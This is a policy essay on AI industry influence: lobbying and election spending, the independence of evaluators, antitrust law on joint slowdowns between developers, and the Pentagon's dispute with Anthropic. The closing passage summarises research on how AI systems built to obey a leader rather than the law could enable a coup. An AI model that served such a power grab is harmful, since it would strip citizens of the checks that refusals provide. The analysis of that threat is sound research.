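Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those three doubted that this applied to frontier AI.

The numbers show how many experts considered a channel important, but don't measure how much it changed any law. The list may also have prompted some answers, and the researchers did not choose their interviewees at random. One sceptic argued that AI developers had not yet found a successful business, and so doubted that companies wanted to keep rivals out. That reason is much less convincing now.

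A later study has a similar limit. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they classify as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count also depends on what journalists chose to report.

### Lobbying and election money

The biggest technology and AI companies spent $109 million on federal lobbying in 2025, including over $26 million by Meta, according to Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026). Some of that money went on subjects other than AI. Frontier developers were far from alone in lobbying on AI. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* counts 774 organisations with lobbyists working on it in 2025.

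Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending is rising fast. Anthropic's rose from $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) to $2.11 million in the third, and OpenAI's rose from $1 million to $1.53 million. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that six companies, including these three, employed 307 lobbyists early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

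Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that declared lobbying spending doesn't show that a company got what it wanted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies lost badly when they asked Congress to block state AI laws, but she attributes the lack of enforceable federal rules to the companies' lobbying. That is possible, but the Trump administration also had its own reasons to prefer light regulation.

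AI industry donors backed opposing sides on regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal rules, received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

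Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The network argued that the bill would help China win the race for AI leadership (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bores lost a congressional primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and the Public First network spent $15 million supporting him.

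NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 were in safe seats. Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. After Bores's defeat, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI employees protested.

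These results make it hard to say what the money bought. It could still matter in Congress, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. A legislator may also soften a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was, and that influence would not appear in any spending record.

Records show that Anthropic gave money to a group supporting stricter rules, but not why. A company might do that because it feared its own technology, because it expected the rules to hurt its rivals, or for both reasons.

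### Who pays and staffs the evaluators

Embedded evaluators are another possible route to capture, because a government that relies on their findings is also exposed to their conflicts of interest. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Both funding claims come from an opinion piece and need checking against METR's accounts and the Accenture contract. Even if the claim about METR is correct, it would show a connection to Anthropic, not that METR had softened its findings.

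The same people also move between developers, evaluators and government. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit where METR began and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Few people outside the developers had the necessary skills, so a ban on former employees would have excluded some of the best evaluators.

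Even a well-funded evaluator depends on developers for access. If three developers lead the field and one shuts an evaluator out, the evaluator loses a third of its most important subjects. It may therefore hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if none of its funding comes from developers.

### Do safety rules protect the largest firms?

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would burden new companies with costs that only rich incumbents can afford. It compares them to 1930s plans to organise American industry into cartels, which would have applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. It also suggests that the real target may be open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's products.

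This argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons and the illegal sellers who profited from the closures. Conversable Economist (2022) explains the economist Sam Peltzman's further point that even a useful safety rule can hurt small firms more than large ones. His examples are drug trials and the American bank rules of 2010, whose costs drove out many small banks.

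To show that a particular AI law protects incumbents, a critic would need to compare compliance costs with revenue, check which firms the law covers, and find out whose proposed wording legislators adopted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a suitable test case.

Suppose its duties cost a large developer $5 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the upper tier, and 0.025 per cent for one with $20 billion. The smaller firm spends forty times as large a share of its revenue, as Peltzman would expect, but 1 per cent is unlikely to put it out of business. If the duties cost $100 million, the smaller firm would spend a fifth of its revenue on them, and the critics would have a much better case.

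The law doesn't cover most start-ups. One that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP has spent roughly $520 million on the run, at 2024 chip rental prices. If its reports cost $1 million, they add about 0.2 per cent to that. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that regulatory barriers don't matter much beside "billion-dollar training runs". Many open-weight developers also escape the law, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

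The history of SB 53 suggests that the rules became weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which carried a threat of damages. After the veto of that bill, legislators wrote SB 53 around company safety plans much like those promised in Seoul. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support rules that codify what they already do, because competitors then have to match them. SB 53 could put this pressure on a large developer that is slow to write its plan, but it has little effect on a small one.

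On this evidence, SB 53 barely protects incumbents from new competitors, though companies may well have helped keep it mild. Requiring a licence before each training run would protect incumbents more, because Google would survive the wait for approval, while a start-up with six months of funding could fail.

Large companies have also fought many safety rules. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a forum post, concludes that every American frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal replacement. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. This is good evidence against a general plan among large firms to use regulation to eliminate rivals. But a company can oppose a bill as a whole while asking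 for a clause that hurts a competitor, so each law has to be assessed separately.

### Safeguards and what they achieve

The best evidence for independent funding comes from an experiment Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could assign evaluators in the same way, but it would have more trouble checking their work, because judgements about a model's intentions, unlike smokestack readings, may not have a right answer.

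Hiring several evaluators helps only if the developer can't choose the most lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that credit ratings became less accurate when a third large agency, Fitch, gained business from the other two. Bond issuers pay these agencies, so an agency has a reason to be generous. A regulator could instead give two evaluators the same model and publish their disagreements, although each additional team increases the risk of leaks.

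Public reporting is cheaper, but most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted it would be enough to restrain industry influence. One thought publishing records of officials' meetings with lobbyists would help slightly. Reports are more useful when outsiders have the skill and money to study them.

Technical staff in government can check companies' claims instead of accepting them, though nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces capture in AI. It also matters who pays the staff, and companies have helped fund technical advisers for Congress. The former staffer thought such expertise made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could mean better laws or merely weaker ones.

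Limits on job moves could stop officials from going straight to a company they have just supervised. These limits are more restrictive when there are few firms. An engineer barred from all the frontier developers for two years has few other places to use the same skills, so the government would have to offer higher pay or lose applicants.

Hospitals, unions and other affected groups could get a formal role while officials are still deciding what a law should cover. An interviewee in Europe thought this early stage might be the most important, because it largely determines what the draft looks like. But consultation takes time, and Ball warns that professions threatened by AI could capture a regulator too. For example, a doctors' association might defend both patients' safety and its members' incomes in the same submission.

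Admiration for the industry is the hardest influence to counter. Many interviewees thought no specific measure would work, though Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds.

### Warning signs an outsider can check

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rule repeats a company's wording | Companies' letters and successive drafts | The company described good practice clearly |
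| Reviews only loosen thresholds or add exemptions | The regulator's published decisions | Large training runs became common and harmless |
| Companies dominate officials' diaries | Registers of meetings | Officials needed technical information |
| Senior officials leave for firms they supervised | Job announcements | Few other employers need their skills |
| One developer provides much of an evaluator's income | The evaluator's accounts | The evaluator is new and has few clients |
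| A testing body stops publishing | Its website | It has lost staff or handles classified work |

Some of these signs have already appeared. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. CAISSI's halt in publishing safety assessments is another possible sign, although its lack of a permanent director may explain that just as well as pressure from developers. An outsider could learn more by asking CAISSI which assessments it has finished, who decided to withhold them, and whether the developers saw them first.

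## Competition law and agreements between rival developers

Even a regulator that no company has captured must decide how far developers may cooperate. Safety policy benefits from having only a few firms that can agree on tests or slow down together. But competition law favours many rivals, each deciding alone what to build and when to sell it, because customers usually lose when rivals make those decisions together.

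A joint slowdown is hard to judge because the same conduct can serve both safety and profit. Suppose five developers each earn $20 billion a year and spend $12 billion of it on training, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other four. A firm that halves its training budget alone falls behind, but if all five do so, customers have no better product to switch to and each firm keeps another $6 billion a year. The slowdown may also make the world safer, but an official who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the firms wanted safety or profit.

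### A pacing agreement under American law

In a pacing agreement, rival developers agree to slow or stage the development or release of more capable models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints.

The plaintiff has to prove that an agreement exists. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI sees this and delays its own, the two have not agreed on anything. But a court can infer an agreement without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy after film distributors responded in the same way to a letter that named all of them as recipients. A court would look for conduct that makes sense only if each firm expected the others to do the same.

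Firms can also agree through a go-between. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels fixed room prices by feeding private data into the same software. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas a year earlier. METR now has evaluators inside Anthropic and an assignment at OpenAI, so both companies have a legal reason to make sure METR never passes one company's release dates to the other.

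The plaintiff then has to show that the agreement restricts competition, which can mean competition to innovate as well as on price. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic, a French technology site, that competition economists look at whether an agreement cuts output before looking at its motive. He thinks the developers limited their options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect.

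The outcome often depends on which of two tests the court applies. A "naked" restraint, one with no purpose except to limit competition, is unlawful per se, and the court won't hear evidence about its effects. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. If the defendant then shows a benefit, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive way to achieve it. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could save an agreement classed as naked. It expects a court to treat firms much more favorably if they fund safety research together while each keeps its own timetable.

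Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument counts only if it shows that the agreement helps competition. An engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law allows no defence based on the "assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Developers who say that racing is dangerous come close to repeating it. They would do better to argue that a common test improves the product, so that hospitals, for example, trust AI enough to buy more of it. Benefits to outsiders, such as Hugging Face, the victim of the attack in July, are harder to fit into this kind of argument.

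David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. This is plausible if the catastrophe would also wreck the market. But the developers would have to convince a judge that the danger is real and that their agreement reduces it, and experts disagree about both.

Lawrence also relies on the ancillary-restraints doctrine, which permits a restriction that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, the buyer of a bakery can make the seller promise not to open another one next door, because the purchase would otherwise be worth much less. If developers build a common test, a promise not to release a model while the test is running might qualify, but a year-long freeze after every model has passed would not, since the test works just as well without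 the freeze.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 gives joint research a little more protection. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government within 90 days of signing risk only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. If an unlawful agreement cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month each, damages for a year would be $360 million instead of $1.08 billion. But the act's definition of a joint venture excludes most restrictions on the members' other research, so it covers a shared safety laboratory but not a cap on each member's own training runs.

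### The carmakers that agreed not to clean too well

European law can also punish rivals for agreeing to limit technology, even if they do not fix prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid injected into diesel exhaust to clean it, and on how far a car should travel between refills. For over five years they avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a common filler neck for the tank.

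The carmakers agreed to do less for public health. Their agreement is closer to a promise among developers not to exceed the minimum safety rules than to a pacing agreement, which would have developers do less of something they consider dangerous. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the American antitrust division, warned of a similar risk in the United States. He said that developers who jointly decided not to deploy safety measures could be accused of agreeing not to improve their products.

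A joint cap on training would still need a justification under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An agreement that restricts competition can be allowed if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition. Under its 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements, the European Commission accepts some benefits to society at large, provided that the customers harmed by the agreement are mostly among those who benefit. ChatGPT's subscribers would benefit from a lower risk of disaster like everyone else, so developers may find safety arguments easier to make under EU law than under US law. They would still have to prove that nothing milder than a cap would work. If the justification fails, the Commission can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide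 turnover.

### Three agreements compared

Suppose the same five developers consider three agreements. Under the first, a developer that discovers a new way of tricking models into helping hackers sends the technical details to the others within a day. Under the second, all five run the same test of a model's hacking ability before releasing it. Under the third, none of them starts a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP during the next year.

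| Agreement | Main legal risk | Likely treatment in the United States | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Release dates or customer names slip into the exchange | Lawful if it stays technical | Lawful if it stays technical |
| Common test before release | The test shuts out smaller rivals, or delays releases for longer than it needs to | Rule of reason, with a good chance of success | Probably lawful if the test is open to all and based on evidence |
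| Joint cap on training | The cap is the whole purpose of the agreement | Possibly unlawful per se, and hard to defend under the rule of reason | Probably a serious restriction that the firms must justify |

The first agreement has a close precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, their position is a useful model for AI, but not for talks about capabilities, training investment or release timing.

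The second depends on who writes the test. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. In 1988, the Supreme Court allowed a plastic conduit manufacturer's antitrust claim to stand. Developers could similarly write a test that only closed models can pass, for instance by requiring that the developer be able to withdraw the model. There might be a good safety reason for that requirement, but it would also remove Moonshot and Z.ai from the market. The five would face less antitrust risk if an independent body wrote the test and any developer could use it at cost.

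The third agreement would probably reduce risk the most if risk grows with the size of training runs, but it is also the hardest to defend. The developers wouldn't be building or sharing anything together, so they couldn't argue that the cap is secondary to a joint project.

### The request for a waiver

The dispute over pacing began before Amodei's essay. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

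*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety research. Its first step was embedded evaluators, and its third was coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step, which caused the legal trouble, was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to Holland & Knight, those limits could apply to training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

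Amodei admitted that some of this was "legally challenging". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as wanting the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), a lawyer at the firm V&E, takes this request to cover discussions between rivals about joint limits on their pace. Such a waiver is less modest than it sounds compared with permission for a cap, because rivals who discuss joint limits are already doing most of what a competition lawyer worries about.

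Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, but their support was less firm than it appeared. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver to do so, The Indian Express reports.

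Objections came quickly from smaller rivals and from competition officials of both parties. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, wrote that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has a stake in the outcome. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

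Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is serious if the leading firms write the cap, because a freeze preserves the current ranking and so disadvantages the firm in first place least, but it is much weaker if someone else writes it.

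On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying American subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for rules either. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

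The subscribers have a difficult case. The executives publicly approved of an idea, but their posts set no limit or date for a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in November. The subscribers also need to show what they lost. The Legal 500 reports that federal judge Rita Lin dismissed a claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers who brought it had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would similarly have to show that a better model would have reached them sooner. Even so, a developer's lawyers may advise silence in response to the suit, even on subjects that rivals could lawfully discuss.

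The Justice Department was more welcoming than Ferguson. Stanley Woodward, then running its antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. The companies wanted more than meetings and guidance. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. On 17 November, competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance, and nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress.

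Amodei then shifted his emphasis from a waiver to legislation. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal rules on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the use of AI to improve AI, and the pace of development.

### Exemptions, letters and mandatory rules

Under current law, developers can still share threat data, do research together and slow down individually. Anthropic has postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. Epoch's capabilities index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. A leader can accept that delay, but not the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless its rivals also slow down.

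A review letter from the Justice Department would help with plans that are probably legal already. The companies describe what they intend to do, and the department tells them whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. A letter doesn't stop a state or a subscriber from suing, though a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive. A letter would suit the common test but do little for a training cap, because the department would have to approve the kind of agreement it normally prosecutes.

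Only Congress can create a new exemption that also blocks private suits. It could model the exemption on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A version for AI could list the permitted subjects, require an official at every meeting, admit any developer that wants to join and expire after two years. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These conditions would reduce that risk but not remove it. The larger weakness is that an exemption permits cooperation but does not require it, so a developer that stays out can keep training while the others wait.

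Mandatory rules bind that developer too. If a law sets the limit, the firms don't need to agree on one, and each can keep competing within it. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a highly capable model to improve future ones, and a power to block training or deployment when safeguards haven't kept up with capabilities. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. Even in the first essay, in a passage The American Conservative quotes, Amodei called regulating all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace them.

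A mandatory limit seems better than a waiver for anything as drastic as a training cap, because legislators would have to defend it in public and courts could review how officials apply it. It also avoids the part of Ferguson's complaint about an exemption, though the rule could still burden new entrants. However, the limit would have to become law, and President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" in September and rejected new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

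### Break-ups, access duties and merger control

Competition authorities can also change the structure of the industry. In Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued that computing power is the best target for such intervention. An authority can measure a company's chips and order it to sell a data centre, whereas engineers may leave if an authority tries to move them to another firm, and sharing data can violate people's privacy. The reasons for aiming safety policy at computing power are much the same, so competition and safety regulators may often want to use the same point of control for different ends. Belfield and Hua also warned that an agreement between companies on secure AI chips could exclude new entrants if it were badly designed.

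A break-up could increase or reduce a government's leverage, depending on which parts of a company it separates. If Google had to separate its cloud business from DeepMind, the laboratory would need an outside supplier of computing power. A regulator could then check the laboratory's reports against the supplier's records, or order the supplier to stop serving the laboratory. Splitting a laboratory in two would reduce the government's leverage, because both halves would want a copy of the same model. The government would then have two firms to supervise and two sets of weights that a spy could steal.

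American courts have recently been reluctant to order break-ups. In September 2026 a judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, even after finding that the company had broken the law, and imposed rules on its conduct instead. Another judge had done the same a year earlier in the case on Google's search engine. Break-ups can also be slow. AT&T's came ten years after the government sued, and a frontier model can be out of date within months.

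Access duties would require a company to deal with rivals or customers on fair terms. In cloud computing, they would help small developers but could weaken a safety regulator, since a provider that cut off a reckless customer might face a discrimination claim. A law could avoid this by guaranteeing access only to developers that meet safety requirements, which would give every developer that rents chips another reason to comply. An exclusive contract with a single supplier makes it easier for a regulator to get complete records, but it may leave customers worse off. In October 2025, eleven consumers sued Microsoft, claiming that its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI with computing power had raised the price of ChatGPT and lowered its quality, according to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters.

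Exclusive access to models is a harder case. A security firm left out of Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes may lose clients to a rival that was admitted. American law generally lets a company choose its own customers, so each developer is fairly safe if it decides alone. If the two agreed to exclude a firm, they could face a claim of organising a boycott. A duty to serve everyone would end the favouritism, but it would also give attackers the capability and immediately end defenders' lead time. Published criteria, an appeal for rejected applicants and a fixed end date would protect competitors with much less risk to safety.

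Merger control may offer the most leverage for the least disruption, because the companies want something that the government can delay or try to block. Authorities sometimes use merger reviews to obtain promises that have little to do with prices. When Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026, twelve states settled their challenge on terms that included an independent board to monitor editorial independence at CBS News and CNN. Two merging AI developers might similarly have to accept an outside evaluator whom they couldn't dismiss. Authorities have this leverage only when firms want to merge, and firms may be able to avoid review by signing a partnership or hiring a rival's staff instead.

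Blocking a merger leaves the government with one more firm to supervise. It also leaves hospitals, banks and ministries with another supplier, so officials can suspend one developer's model without shutting down the services that rely on it.

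## Concentrated power as the price of leverage

A government that relies on a few firms may be unable to punish any of them, so officials need a backup supplier. Concentration also creates the danger that a government could use its power over a few developers for purposes unrelated to safety, or that the few people who control the strongest models could stop needing anyone else's cooperation.

### Firms that a government can't afford to lose

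The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in politics even when it doesn't lobby. Companies decide where to build and whom to hire, and a government can tempt them to invest but can't order them to. If they invest less, people lose their jobs and blame the government, so officials try to avoid policies that companies would dislike. In a 1982 essay Lindblom compared the market to a prison, because companies punish an unwelcome policy by cutting back, without needing to conspire.

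This structural power also depends on what a firm could lose. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008, in which both governments faced a handful of large banks. American officials got even healthy banks to accept government capital, because those banks earned most of their money in the United States and needed its regulators' goodwill. HSBC, also healthy, earned most of its money outside Britain and could turn the British government down.

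AI developers now support a lot of investment. Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in spending commitments in November 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Spread over five years, that would be $180 billion a year, or about 4 per cent of the more than $4 trillion that American businesses invest annually. The comparison is rough because some of the money will go abroad or pay for running costs.

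Anthropic can also cut some of this spending quickly. It has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029, but from early next year either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX got 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, reportedly Anthropic. A government that forced Anthropic to stop training could therefore hurt SpaceX, which launches American military satellites.

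A government's threat to ban an AI developer is less believable when it has few suppliers. Suppose three developers each do a third of a government's AI work, and each could take on 10 per cent more. If the government bans one, the other two can absorb only a fifth of the banned firm's work, leaving 27 per cent of the government's total undone. With ten equal developers, the other nine could absorb nine tenths of the banned firm's work, leaving only 1 per cent of the total undone.

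In 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but he gave the Defense Department and some others six months to replace them. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed. Trump gave the order despite the military's dependence on Claude, so dependence does not always protect a firm.

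### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can inspect developers, stop releases or cut off customers can also use those powers for other purposes. It could refuse to license a training run until the developer makes its model avoid criticising the president. Account records that help catch hackers could also help the police find protesters.

Having more developers protects people against censorship but makes it easier for an army to get around a firm that refuses to supply it. A censor needs every developer to obey, because users can otherwise switch to one that doesn't. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is 59 per cent with five developers and 12 per cent with twenty. An army that wants a model for a controversial use needs only one willing supplier. If each developer has an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing,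 the army's chance of finding at least one is 67 per cent with five developers and 99 per cent with twenty.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute of the second kind. The Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other model-makers accepted the department's standard.

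On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was too dangerous for the military to use and also too important for it to lose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which Congress had written in 2010 to keep hostile actors from sabotaging military systems.

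The department had a serious argument, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a president who misuses the army. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted the department to call the company whenever it needed an exception, which would be impractical in battle. The department also feared that Anthropic could secretly train its policy preferences into a model before delivery.

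Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. It had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department could therefore have stopped buying Claude without punishing Anthropic, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

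Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it and denied the company a fair process. Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat in a memo on 2 March, but two days later he emailed Dario Amodei that a contract was "very close". Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

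The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the department, finding that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

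The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided as of 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the rehearing.

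Anthropic argues that the ruling could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This matters for safety policy because many safeguards consist of a model refusing certain requests. If a developer can be labeled a security risk over a refusal it openly disclosed, it could lose its military business for following a safety regulator's advice.

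### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take control of a country. They reason that rulers have always needed other people. In August 1991, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Leaders who could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems would no longer have to worry about such refusals. If an army built those systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, a takeover would not require secrecy.

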